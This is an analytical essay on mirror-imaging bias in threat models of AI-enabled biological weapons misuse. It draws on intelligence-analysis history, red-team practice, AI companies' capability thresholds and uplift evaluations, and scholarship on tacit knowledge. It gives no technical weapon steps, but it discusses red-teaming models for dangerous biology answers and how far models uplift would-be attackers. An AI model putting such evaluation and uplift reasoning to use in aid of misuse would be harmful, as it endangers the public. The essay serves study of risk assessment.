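# Mirror-Imaging in Threat Models of AI-Enabled Biological Misuse

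## Mirror-imaging, red-hat analysis and what a threat model contains

Mirror-imaging is the error of assuming that an adversary shares one's own goals, values, reasoning or abilities. The term comes from intelligence analysis, where officers must use incomplete information to predict what foreign leaders will do. The concept also applies to newer work in which AI companies, government institutes and research groups assess whether an AI system could help someone make a biological weapon. They can rarely observe the attacker they worry about, so they have to imagine one and choose their tests, test subjects and alarm levels with that person in mind.

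Much of their effort goes into measuring uplift, which is how much better a person performs with AI than with other resources such as the internet. Much of the dispute over their results concerns tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to write down.

### The error as intelligence writers describe it

In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book compiled from articles written for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986, Heuer (1999) describes mirror-imaging as a way of filling gaps in knowledge. An analyst who does not know how the other side thinks assumes it will do what the United States would do in the same position. The usual sign is a phrase such as "if I were running the Indian Government". In 1977, for example, American intelligence had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts, especially those who knew the country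 least, dismissed it because they thought South Africa had no enemy against whom a nuclear weapon would be useful. They were judging South Africa's interests from an American perspective, when what mattered was how South Africa saw them. Heuer accepts that an analyst with no insight into the other side may have nothing else to go on, but says the analyst should then put little confidence in the result.

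Even trained people keep mirror-imaging. The anthropologist Rob Johnston, who carried out several hundred interviews in the American intelligence agencies for the CIA's *Analytic Culture in the US Intelligence Community* (2005), prefers the word ethnocentrism. He argues that the error is hard to catch because the person making it does not notice that any information is missing, and he uses himself as an example. As an American student in 1989, he watched the protests in Tiananmen Square and expected the Chinese government to compromise, since he could not picture soldiers firing on students and assumed that any right-minded citizen would side with them. He had taken the people most like him to represent the whole population. Years later he did fieldwork in and around Beijing and found people preoccupied with the Cultural Revolution of the 1960s, when student militants had helped plunge the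 country into a decade of chaos. They did not approve of the killings, but they feared disorder more. Johnston also cites a 1987 Chinese survey in which only about 10 per cent of 1,373 respondents defined democracy by elected leaders or by limited and divided power.

The best-known case is a war. On 6 October 1973 a CIA assessment informed Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, that war between Israel and its neighbours Egypt and Syria was unlikely. Kissinger had learned from other sources, hours before, that it had started. Jack Davis, who spent half a century at the CIA as an analyst, manager and teacher, reconstructed the mistake in an essay that Bruce (2016) reprinted in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis*. The analysts had seen both armies mobilise. They took the movements for exercises, or for precautions against an Israeli attack, because they held two beliefs about the other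 side:

- Shrewd authoritarian rulers do not start wars that they know they will lose badly.
- Egypt would need several years to rebuild the air force that Israel had all but destroyed in 1967, and would not attack before then.

Both were wrong. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, was convinced he would lose power unless he risked a war, which he hoped would restart negotiations over the Sinai peninsula. He planned to counter Israeli aircraft with Soviet-supplied surface-to-air missiles, so he did not need the air force.

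Davis calls this kind of mistake "rationality or coherence bias". Analysts want a coherent story, and they fill its gaps with what would make sense to an American-trained rationalist. But his account also allows for other causes. Egypt ran a deception campaign that encouraged the belief about the air force, and Israeli intelligence, which was closest to the scene, held the same belief. Davis thinks veteran analysts have some justification for objecting to the charge of mirror-imaging, since many of them spend years studying the leaders in question. He also concedes that anecdotes are no substitute for controlled experiments, and the 1973 case shows how the error works but not how often it happens.

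### Projecting motives and projecting skill

Correcting one of the two mistaken beliefs of 1973 would not have corrected the other. An analyst who understood that Sadat wanted a war for bargaining purposes could still have expected no attack until the new aircraft arrived, and one who understood the missiles could still have assumed that no sensible ruler would start a losing war. Most definitions combine the two mistakes or leave out the one about ability. The University at Albany's *Glossary of Common Red Teaming Terms* lists worldview, values, perceptions, goals and decision process as the things an analyst wrongly assumes an adversary shares, but it does not list ability.

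Weapons assessment needs to distinguish between two kinds of mirror-imaging, projecting goals and reasoning and projecting skill. An evaluator who projects goals and reasoning assumes that the attacker wants what the evaluator would want in that position and would weigh risks and alternatives the same way. An evaluator who projects skill assumes that the attacker finds the same things easy. One form of this second mistake is the curse of expertise, the difficulty experts have in predicting how people without their knowledge will perform, which psychologists have studied experimentally. A biologist with twenty years at the bench, for example, may no longer remember which parts of a routine procedure baffled her at the start. An evaluator who mostly reads and writes for a living may make a different mistake and assume that understanding a text is most of the attacker's work too.

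Davis describes a "paradox of expertise", which is easily confused with the curse of expertise. He means that specialists are slow to accept signs of a break with the usual pattern because they have invested heavily in a picture of how things normally go. The curse of expertise is a failure to foresee other people's difficulties rather than a failure to foresee change, and an expert can suffer from either without the other.

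The two projections also call for different evidence. What attackers have written, said and done is evidence of their goals. Watching people of modest training try a task is a better way to learn what they can manage. A biosecurity team could run such trials very well and still know nothing about attackers' goals.

An analyst who has learned to distrust mirror-imaging may overcorrect and decide that the adversary is a fanatic who doesn't calculate as other people do, or is too incompetent to do anything difficult. An analyst who assumes a fanatic will find every scenario equally believable, and one who assumes incompetence will find none worth a precaution. Both stop looking for the adversary's reasons. Yet the leaders in Davis's own examples had understandable reasons for what they did. When the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev put nuclear missiles in Cuba in 1962, he thought that defying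 American warnings threatened his hold on power less than refusing his own military's demands would. Saddam Hussein was deliberately vague in 2002 about whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction because he feared what Iran would do if it knew he had none. Davis calls Saddam's calculation seemingly distorted, and perhaps it was, but anyone who knew what he feared could follow it. An adversary shares only some of the analyst's reasoning, and the analyst needs evidence about that adversary to learn which parts.

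### Red-hat analysis and red teams

In red-hat analysis, the standard countermeasure to mirror-imaging, analysts try to reason as a particular adversary would, given its culture, aims and constraints. *Red Hat Analysis* (MacDonald, 2017) traces the method to practices that armed forces developed for war games. The IrregularChat Wiki's *Structured Analytic Techniques (SATs)* gives a short version, taken from a textbook of intelligence cases. People who know the adversary or its surroundings silently write down what the adversary would consider before acting, then sort the notes into themes.

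The university textbook *Security Analysis Text* gives a fuller version of red-hat analysis. The group should include members who speak the adversary's language or have lived in its culture, and it should work in isolation from outside influence. Its members ask themselves questions in the first person, such as what their personal concerns would be and whom they would turn to for an opinion. They finish by drafting papers as the adversary's staff might write them, including a threat assessment in which the analysts' home country is the threat. The first person matters because, as Heuer held, merely imagining how a foreign leader will react, which analysts do all the time, is not role-playing. He held that only acting the part, in a group, breaks the analyst's habits of thought.

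A red team is a group that plays the adversary in an exercise or test so that defenders can learn from it, and red teaming is the activity. Sources use these terms inconsistently. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) reserves "red team" for a group that challenges its own organisation's plans and assumptions, uses "red cell" for a group that adopts the viewpoint or persona of an adversary, and notes that people often confuse the two. The Albany glossary uses both terms for the surrogate adversary. *Security Analysis Text* uses "red team analysis" for what others call red-hat analysis, and the Turkish article *Yapılandırılmış İstihbarat Analiz Tekniklerinden Kırmızı Takım (Şapka) Analizinin Önemi Üzerine Bir Bakış* (Çencen and Kocamanoğlu, 2024) has both names in its title. The CIA's Red Cell, which its director George Tenet formed days after the attacks of 11 September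 2001, is a red team by the British definitions, because its job, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team*, was to "tell me things that others don't".

A red team that attacks a computer network, or questions an AI model in search of dangerous answers, finds out what someone with the team's abilities could do, whereas analysts doing red-hat analysis try to work out what a particular adversary would do. A team of specialists can extract alarming material from a model without learning whether anyone else would think to ask for it, understand the reply, or want to act on it.

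People playing the adversary can still assume that it resembles them. Johnston sat on a Defense Department red team of eleven people who had to simulate a foreign opponent. Seven held doctorates, nine were white men, and one man came from the region concerned. Their scenarios often featured an adversary who behaved like an educated, middle-class American. The man from the region kept objecting, sometimes on the ground that "They don't think that way" and sometimes that a plan was far too complex or needed too much direct communication. The team was thus projecting both its own reasoning and its own organisational capabilities onto the adversary. It paid him little attention because he had no academic standing. This is one participant's recollection of one exercise. Artner, Girven and Bruce, in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, found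 few studies evaluating the wider family of techniques, with mixed results.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model is a written account of who might cause harm, why, with what skills and resources, and through which broad stages. Everyone who worries about an attack has a picture of the attacker, but other people can dispute that picture only once somebody has written it down.

A full threat model starts with the actor, who may be a lone individual, a small group, a large organisation or a state. It then sets out the actor's aim, which may be to kill as many people as possible, frighten a government, take revenge on a particular enemy or win a following. The last three may require much less destruction, or none. The choice of weapon is a separate step, because someone who wants mass harm does not necessarily want a biological weapon. Specialists in biology can easily skip this step,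 because they work on one kind of weapon and often imagine an attacker who has already chosen it.

Skill covers formal training and tacit knowledge, and resources cover money, time, premises and colleagues. Persistence is whether the actor keeps going through failed attempts, boredom, quarrels and the fear of arrest. It has little to do with intelligence, and an afternoon's test can hardly measure it. The last part is the outcome, which ranges from nothing, through a few injuries, to the catastrophe that prompted the exercise. A model that leaves out one of these parts still contains an assumption about it, usually that the attacker is like the evaluator.

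### One test result, two conclusions

Some arithmetic makes the consequences easier to see. Every number that follows is invented. Let *N* be the number of people in a decade who want to cause mass harm, *b* the share of them who choose biology, *p* the share of those who persist, and *s* the share of the persistent who succeed. The expected number of successful attacks in the decade is then

*R* = *N* × *b* × *p* × *s*

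Suppose 1,000 people want to cause mass harm, 1 per cent of them choose biology, 10 per cent of those persist, and 1 per cent of those who persist succeed. Then ten people choose biology, one persists, and *R* is 0.01, or one success in a hundred decades.

Now an AI company runs a test in which volunteers with only the internet complete 10 per cent of a set of laboratory-related tasks, and similar volunteers who also have an AI model complete 30 per cent. Two evaluators read the result. The skills evaluator takes the first three factors as given and varies only the last, success. The motives evaluator takes persistence and success as given and varies only the first two factors.

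| Invented figures | Want mass harm (*N*) | Choose biology (*b*) | Persist (*p*) | Succeed (*s*) | Expected successes (*R*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 1% | 0.01 |
| Skills evaluator, after the test | 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 3% | 0.03 |
| Motives evaluator, low case | 200 | 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 0.0002 |
| Motives evaluator, high case | 2,000 | 2% | 10% | 1% | 0.04 |

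The skills evaluator concludes that AI has tripled the danger and that the company needs stronger safeguards. The motives evaluator sees no reason to change any figure, because the volunteers' scores are not evidence about how many people want mass harm or which weapon they would pick. This evaluator is troubled by the two-hundredfold gap between the low and high cases, which is much larger than a tripling, and thinks the sensible next step is to find out more about attackers.

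Both evaluators' arithmetic is correct, but they are answering different questions. The skills evaluator is estimating how much AI changes the risk, and the motives evaluator is estimating how large the risk is. Each needs the other's answer. Tripling *s* adds 0.0004 expected successes in the low case and 0.08 in the high case, so a company that knows only the ratio cannot tell how much a safeguard is worth. The motives evaluator's wide range does not show that AI makes no difference, because tripling *s* triples both ends of the range.

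Each evaluator also makes an assumption that the table does not show. The skills evaluator assumes that a threefold gain among volunteers on set tasks means a threefold gain in the success rate of real attackers on a whole project. This is right only if the volunteers resemble the attackers and the tasks resemble the hard parts of the project, and this is where skill projection enters the estimate. The motives evaluator assumes that the factors do not affect each other, but people may choose a weapon partly because they have heard that it has become easier to make. If the test result became widely known and the share choosing biology doubled to 2 per cent, *R* would rise to 0.06 with the new success rate, and the motives evaluator would have been wrong to set the test aside.

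Even that figure holds only if the ten newcomers are as determined as the original ten. If only 1 per cent of them persisted, rather than 10 per cent, they would add a tenth of a persistent attacker, and *R* would be 0.033, barely above the skills evaluator's figure. If nobody new took up biology but AI help kept discouraged people going, so that persistence doubled to 20 per cent, *R* would again be 0.06.

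## The view that the main danger is an unskilled person made capable by AI

Many people in AI companies and technical biosecurity groups think like the skills evaluator in the arithmetic above. They picture the attacker as someone who already wants to kill on a large scale and lacks only the competence, which an AI model could now supply.

### The argument from a larger pool of attackers

Biological attacks are very rare. One explanation, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026), is that people who want to commit mass murder seldom have the training and resources to do it with a pathogen. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, fears that AI will give more of them the ability. In an essay that Transformer quotes, he writes that renting a powerful model "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". He suspects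 that there are many such people, and that one of them would eventually kill millions if doing so became easy. He also worries that AI will let trained people do more damage.

Nobody's motives have to change for the argument to work. Take some invented numbers, and suppose that each person with both the wish and the means to attempt an attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding in a given year. If there are *n* such people, the chance of at least one success in ten years is

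1 − (1 − 0.0001)^(10*n*)

which comes to about 1 per cent for ten people and about 63 per cent for a thousand. Someone who accepts those figures hardly needs to know what any of the thousand is thinking. As in the earlier arithmetic, though, newcomers may count for less than the people already in the pool. If each of the 990 had only a hundredth of the original ten's chance of success, the figure for the decade would be about 2 per cent, so a great deal depends on how far AI can bring them.

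Some test results suggest that AI could make an unskilled person much more capable. SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risk, helped to create the Virology Capabilities Test to probe tacit knowledge of laboratory troubleshooting. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of the expert virologists who took it. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the same test, against an expert average of 0.22, according to the system card (the document a company publishes with a new model) that Anthropic released in September 2026. Jasper Götting of SecureBio suggests that people call such knowledge tacit because a person needs years of experience to hold so many scattered facts together, whereas a model does not.

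Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, arguing that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge and so create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His success shows that a determined person can sometimes do what specialists would have thought beyond him, but the example is from chemistry, and it doesn't show how many others failed. Specialists still dispute how much tacit knowledge matters. In a trial by the non-profit Active Site, which Transformer also describes, novices with a mid-2025 model did not do significantly better at laboratory tasks than novices with only the internet.

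This view also has support outside the AI companies. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed more than 100 national security experts, and 70 per cent thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. They saw the main threat as AI lowering the barrier for less-skilled actors and states, according to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). Yet most of the biosecurity experts whom Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices.

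### Whom the companies' thresholds describe

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which an AI company's own policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic each have one threshold for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with new weapons, and both describe them in terms of a person or team the model might help.

OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets its threshold for known weapons at meaningful assistance to "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* similarly refers to "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as undergraduate STEM degrees. The threshold in the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes actors by their resources (low to medium) instead of their training.

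The "unskilled" person in this debate usually has some technical education, but it is unclear how much that education would help. A mathematics graduate and a microbiology graduate both fit Anthropic's example, though the mathematician may have no laboratory experience. Defining the person by resources is no more precise about skill, because a rich amateur would be classed as skilled and a poor postdoctoral researcher as unskilled.

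The thresholds for new weapons concern quite different people. OpenAI's applies if a model can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or if a model connected to laboratory equipment could complete the whole job without human intervention. Anthropic's applies if "a well-resourced team" could use the model instead of having to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds. In a footnote, Anthropic describes this team as having millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading programmes, and says it has in mind teams that would be "realistic for real-world threat actors".

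In 2025 Anthropic set its upper threshold at substantial help to a moderately resourced state programme, and in May 2026 it revised the threshold to match more closely the threat it was concerned about. There is a large difference between helping a team and replacing its scarcest member. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged the model to be below the new-weapons threshold, but called that judgment much less clear than for earlier models.

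Anthropic was unsure whether Mythos 5.1 had passed the known-weapons threshold and "conservatively" treated it as having done so. It judged that the model had not passed the new-weapons threshold, because the model was weak at new ideas and strategic judgment and made mistakes that only people with significant expertise would catch. In November, it reached the same verdict on the new-weapons threshold for Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with that verdict but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what result would have reversed it. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

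OpenAI has had the same difficulty at the lower threshold. In April 2025 it said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, and it used the phrase again for GPT-5.2 that December.

### Who writes and runs the assessments

Changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are proposed by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. The board approves the changes after consulting the Long Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. Anthropic does not describe the professional training of the people who draft the thresholds, but it discloses more about those who run the tests.

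For Mythos 5.1, the company used a panel of experts in chemical and biological defence, virology and biosecurity. In a separate exercise, five biologists with doctorates worked with language-model specialists. The company's own science and engineering fellows also joined the red-teaming for the first time. SecureBio, the consultancy Deloitte and the contractor Signature Science helped develop automated tests of knowledge about known weapons, and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics worked on the tests of biological design. From what is public, other developers appear to use a similar mix of testers. Google had experts red-team Gemini 3 Pro for biological risks, and SecureBio has tested OpenAI's models.

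The people who build these threat models mostly know biology, chemistry or AI models. Some defence specialists may also know a good deal about weapons programmes and the people who ran them. Anthropic also has a threat intelligence team that investigates real misuse of its products and describes cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). But the company asks outside reviewers of its risk reports to have incentives to be candid, no conflicts of interest and expertise in evaluating dangerous AI capabilities. It does not ask for knowledge of terrorism or of any particular adversary, though it may divide a report among reviewers with different subjects.

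In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic gave uncertainty about "threat actor characteristics and skill levels" as the first reason it could not easily infer real-world danger from strong test results. In an earlier system card, quoted by Transformer, it wrote that it had a limited understanding of threat actors, partly because of restrictions on access to information.

### Whether a capability measure can do without a user

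A critic may suspect that evaluators with this training imagine an attacker who works the way they do. Defenders of the thresholds can reply that the thresholds are based on what a model can do, so they don't require a psychological profile of the attacker.

That reply is correct for some tests. Evaluators can score a model's answers about virology without imagining a user, and the user's skill is irrelevant to the part of OpenAI's new-weapons threshold that covers work without human intervention. Someone would still have to want the weapon and start the system, but evaluators do not need to consider how well that person handles a failed experiment.

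The Mythos 5.1 results show that uplift depends heavily on who is using the model. Anthropic asked its expert red-teamers to rate the model's help from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). Two chemistry experts thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. The biology experts' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its mistakes, while others tended to carry them forward. Anthropic's fellows needed their own subject knowledge to ask questions that produced useful answers, and reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible.

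A defensive exercise gave more reason to doubt that expertise is a barrier. Teams of biologists had 16 hours to devise a way to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease, and graders could not reliably tell the work of teams with plant-disease specialists from that of general microbiologists. The best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. However, every biologist in the exercise had a doctorate. The result is therefore good evidence that AI can help trained scientists work in a neighbouring field, but much weaker evidence about a lone graduate in some other subject, which is the person described in the known-weapons threshold.

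Whoever chooses the test subjects therefore assumes something about the attacker's skill. This assumption matters more because so much of the evidence comes from people working with the model. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 decision, highlights this reliance on labour-intensive human evaluations.

Evaluators have to make assumptions about an attacker's persistence and goals as well as skill. In its February report, Anthropic expected that non-experts would need guidance over weeks if not months, though it said it could not be confident of this. It also expected that relevant attackers would pursue the kinds of use it had planned for, a range it describes as quite broad. Both assumptions may well be right, but no test of a model can confirm them. The defenders' reply answers the narrower charge that they must know why someone wants mass death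 before they can find out whether a model would help, but they still have to describe the person being helped.

### Assuming the worst on purpose

A defender of this view can accept all this and reply that its assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people who have basic scientific training. Anthropic called this a "precautionary decision", and it did not need to show that such a person would succeed.

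When a safeguard is cheap and the potential loss is enormous, a more accurate understanding of attackers may not change the decision to adopt it. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit and a catastrophe costs 1 million. The safeguard is worth having if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one in a million. Suppose also that the evaluator believes it lowers the chance by one in a thousand. Even if a poor understanding of attackers has made that estimate 200 times too high, the true reduction is one in 200,000, and the safeguard is still worth having.

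When a company conservatively treats a model as having passed a threshold, it is deciding how to act under uncertainty. That uncertainty is a good reason for a safeguard, but people who cite the safeguard as proof that a novice could build a weapon are mistaken, because the company adopted it as a precaution and not because it had found this to be true.

The worst-case attacker is also hard to identify. A highly skilled attacker is more dangerous than an unskilled one but needs less help with a known weapon, and so gains less from it. A complete beginner has the most to learn but may fail even with help. The largest uplift probably goes to someone in between, but evaluators need evidence about people to determine that skill level. The same problem affects how evaluators count potential attackers. In May 2025 Anthropic reasoned that its known-weapons threat model depended on large numbers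 of people having access, so a relatively small number of extra people would not significantly affect the risk. That conclusion need not follow if the extra people are much better trained than the others.

Precaution can also hold back defensive research. Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, and as Mythos, which organisations doing beneficial biomedical work must apply to use, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In the crop-protection exercise, seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, which gives some idea of what a defensive researcher loses without access. Attention is also limited, and David Manheim, the founder of a non-profit concerned with long-term risks, told Transformer that the "vast majority" of measures needed to reduce biological risk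 have nothing to do with AI. Worst-case reasoning can justify each of those measures separately, but it cannot rank them, because ranking requires estimating which attacks are likely and therefore considering the attackers again.

### Whether past attackers are a poor guide

The last argument for this view is that past attackers may be a poor guide to future ones. According to Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history. If lack of skill kept most would-be attackers from trying, the record contains only the few who overcame that barrier, and evaluators can learn little from it about who would try once the barrier was gone.

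The argument is sound if skill was the main barrier. Transformer gives a reason to doubt that it was. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern American history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Almost none of the many people with relevant training have used it for a biological attack.

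Defenders of this view can answer that trained biologists are an unusual group. Years of study may select for people who are patient, have stable careers and have a lot to lose, so their restraint would not reliably predict what angrier people would do with the same abilities. This is plausible, but the defence was supposed to make studying attackers unnecessary, and it now depends on a claim about how motive and skill are related in a population. If violent intent is much more common among people without training, AI could increase the danger by more than the number of newly capable people suggests. If those same people also tend to give up or prefer simpler weapons, the increase could be much smaller.

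AI companies can watch for untrained people seeking this kind of help. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted five potential instances of people using its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Bettelheim and Owens report that in two of them the users were researchers seeking help with high-risk work on dangerous viruses. Anthropic associated the cases with research efforts linked to "state actors of concern" and did not take them as a sign of imminent attack. Such actors are very different from the malicious but otherwise average person in Amodei's essay. Five cases that one company happened to catch cannot rule out that kind of person, especially since intent is hard to establish from a conversation. But if AI is leading untrained people to attempt biological weapons, company records like these should be among the first places they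 appear.

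## The view that technical evaluators overlook know-how and organisation

Trained biologists are plentiful and biological attacks are rare, which could mean that very few biologists want to carry one out. Scholars who study how scientists work think there is another explanation, which is that a degree, a published method and equipment get a person much less far than technical experts suppose, because making a weapon also takes practised skill and a working organisation. In their view, the experts focus on visible resources and overlook skills that they themselves learned and now use without thinking.

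This view appealed to Amesh Adalja, who lectures on biosecurity. *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (Adalja, 2015) reviews a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University. She and her close collaborator Kathleen Vogel are the view's chief advocates. In the review, Adalja recalls presenting the "standard narrative" of easily made weapons countless times, adding only that the makers would need a good deal of tacit knowledge. Almost every time, someone in the audience asked why, in that case, nobody had carried out a large attack, and he was seldom satisfied with his own answer.

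### What technical assessments count

*The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis*, Vogel's 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, lists what American assessments of biological weapons usually consider: written knowledge in papers, textbooks and databases; the products of biotechnology; the availability of materials, equipment and money; and the global spread of the industry. Analysts who count these things see a steeply rising threat. They tend to leave out the know-how that people acquire in the laboratory, the work of finding out why something has failed, and the conditions that equipment needs in order to work in a new place. They also overlook how well-resourced drug and biotechnology companies have struggled to turn new techniques to their own purposes.

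Vogel attributes this to mastery rather than carelessness, citing David Gooding, a scholar of science, who argued that the skills behind a procedure "drop out of the account" as people master it. This curse of expertise can affect a whole laboratory, because colleagues who trained in the same way overlook the same skills and are unlikely to point them out. Often the skills come to light only when an outsider asks questions.

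In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes asking a former Soviet weapons scientist, soon after the anthrax letters of 2001, whether a terrorist group could make a weapon of that kind. He told her that of course it was easy. She then asked him to go through the process from beginning to end. At each stage he thought of something else the group would have to know and of specialists it would have to recruit, since no one person could cover everything. By the end he had decided that it was not so simple. She says former American weapons scientists reacted the same way.

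The story shows that an expert's first answer can leave out most of his own training. It is weaker evidence of how hard the work is, because she doesn't say how many scientists she questioned this way, and almost any job sounds harder once someone lists everything it involves.

She also blames a habit carried over from assessing nuclear weapons. A nuclear programme needs rare material that only expensive and conspicuous plants can produce, so analysts can sensibly judge it by its access to that material. When they applied the same test to biology, where most equipment has ordinary civilian uses, they concluded that an attacker would face few obstacles. The United States ended its own biological weapons programme in 1969, and since then it has had no working specialists with the authority to correct them. Officials have repeated since the 1980s that such weapons are easy to make.

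### A revolution or an evolution

The dispute involves two accounts of how biotechnology changes. Speakers contrasted them at a September 2012 workshop in London, which Vogel helped to arrange and which scientists, social scientists and intelligence officers attended. Gerald Epstein, a senior official at the US Department of Homeland Security, described the "biotech revolution" model, in which technology is the main driver. In this model, techniques improve at a steady or accelerating rate and become cheaper, more familiar and less dependent on skill, a process known as deskilling. States and terrorists readily exploit whatever becomes available, so the threat grows quickly.

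Paul Martin, a sociologist at the University of Sheffield, described the alternative, which Vogel calls "biotech evolution". It draws on detailed case studies, some of which followed a technology for 20 to 30 years. Few innovations succeeded, and those that did usually took about 35 years to become useful. The work was collaborative and depended on economic, political and institutional conditions as much as on the science.

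An agency that sees biotechnology as a revolution will look for more biologists, as American agencies did when they filled their advisory groups with technical experts. One that sees it as an evolution will also want people who study training, management and failed projects. Vogel proposes a red team of outsiders to challenge the technical experts. The team would examine particular people, their workplace and their materials, rather than what biotechnology in general makes possible.

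Vogel openly sides with the second model but concedes that its evidence comes from commercial products, not weapons. This is a serious limitation, because thirty-five years is the time from a new idea to a useful product, which is a poor guide to how long a latecomer needs to copy something that others have already made routine. A technique may take decades to mature and then spread quickly. The revolution model has a different flaw, since it assumes that people can use whatever they can obtain.

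### Skill that does not travel on paper

Vogel's best-known example of that gap is a virology experiment published in 2002. Policymakers were alarmed because they assumed that anyone who read the article could repeat the work. But people who had the written instructions and free access to the materials tried and failed, because they lacked practical know-how that the original team had.

An example from physics shows how such know-how spreads. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley in the Hear This Idea interview, Western scientists could not match Soviet measurements of sapphire quality for years and suspected the Soviets of making them up. After the Cold War, a former Soviet scientist visited a British laboratory and showed his hosts the trick, which was to grease a thread with oil from human skin instead of animal fat. The British scientists still needed about a year of practice to get the same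 results.

She thinks the demonstration also encouraged persistence, because people who have seen a thing done will keep trying through repeated failures, whereas people who haven't may decide it is impossible and stop. If so, tacit knowledge affects persistence as well as skill, and an evaluator who estimates the two separately will miss the connection.

### Teams, loyalty and secrecy

Vogel cites research on know-how that team members hold jointly and no single person has, and work by Benjamin Sims of Los Alamos National Laboratory on the managerial skill of getting different specialists to contribute to one goal. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues in *Barriers to bioweapons* that such intangible factors constrain small state programmes and terrorist groups as well as large programmes. Secrecy makes matters worse by keeping knowledge from the people who need it.

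According to her interviews with weapons scientists, the Soviet Union recruited leading virologists when it opened a new weapons facility in the 1970s, and they spent about five years learning weapons work even though experienced colleagues from another facility were training them. American veterans told her they had needed about two decades before they felt they knew enough. If those figures are typical, the restraint of trained biologists is less remarkable, because most of them couldn't make a weapon anyway.

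A secret programme divides its staff so that nobody can betray the whole of it, but this also keeps scientists from finding colleagues who have already solved their problems. Its leaders also promote people they trust. Iraq replaced competent scientists with loyal ones, she says, and South Africa at one point put a dentist in charge of a facility because he was loyal to the head of the programme.

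None of this made weapons impossible, since by her own count the United States and the Soviet Union both produced them. In *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of her book with her reply, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery asks why governments shouldn't let their enemies waste effort on something so difficult. She answers that what is unachievable in one setting may be achievable in another, and that ignoring a programme would give it the time and stability it needs.

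She would prefer officials to stop saying publicly that the weapons are easy to make. Her book quotes Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy head, as saying that the group became interested because its enemies kept saying they feared such weapons were simple to produce. If he meant it, exaggerating how easy a weapon is to make can lead people to pursue it.

### The argument applied to AI

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument about AI in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They examine two threat models. In one, a chatbot helps an attacker find information and plan. In the other, the attacker uses specialised AI tools, trained on biological data, to design something harmful. Both models cover part of the chain of events from a person's intention to a release. The researchers found no studies connecting better access to information with success in the rest of the chain,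 so they call for analysis of the whole chain, including materials, specialist skills and facilities. They also observe that papers on AI safety and papers on biological risk management seldom cite each other.

An attacker's chance of success depends on carrying out a plan as well as producing one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of producing a sound plan and, given a sound plan, a 1 per cent chance of carrying it out. The overall chance of success is 0.5 per cent. An AI model that only improved planning could at most double this to 1 per cent, by making every plan sound. If the model also raised the chance of carrying out the plan to 5 per cent, the overall chance would be 5 per cent, ten times the original figure. An evaluator who tests only planning cannot distinguish between these two cases.

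Their survey of the evidence is now mostly of historical interest, though the case for studying the whole chain does not depend on the results they reviewed. Those studies used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 and found little or no significant uplift. They concluded that the danger lay in the future, but said it would be irresponsible to dismiss it. Later models have outscored most expert virologists on questions about troubleshooting, which Vogel lists among the things technical assessments omit.

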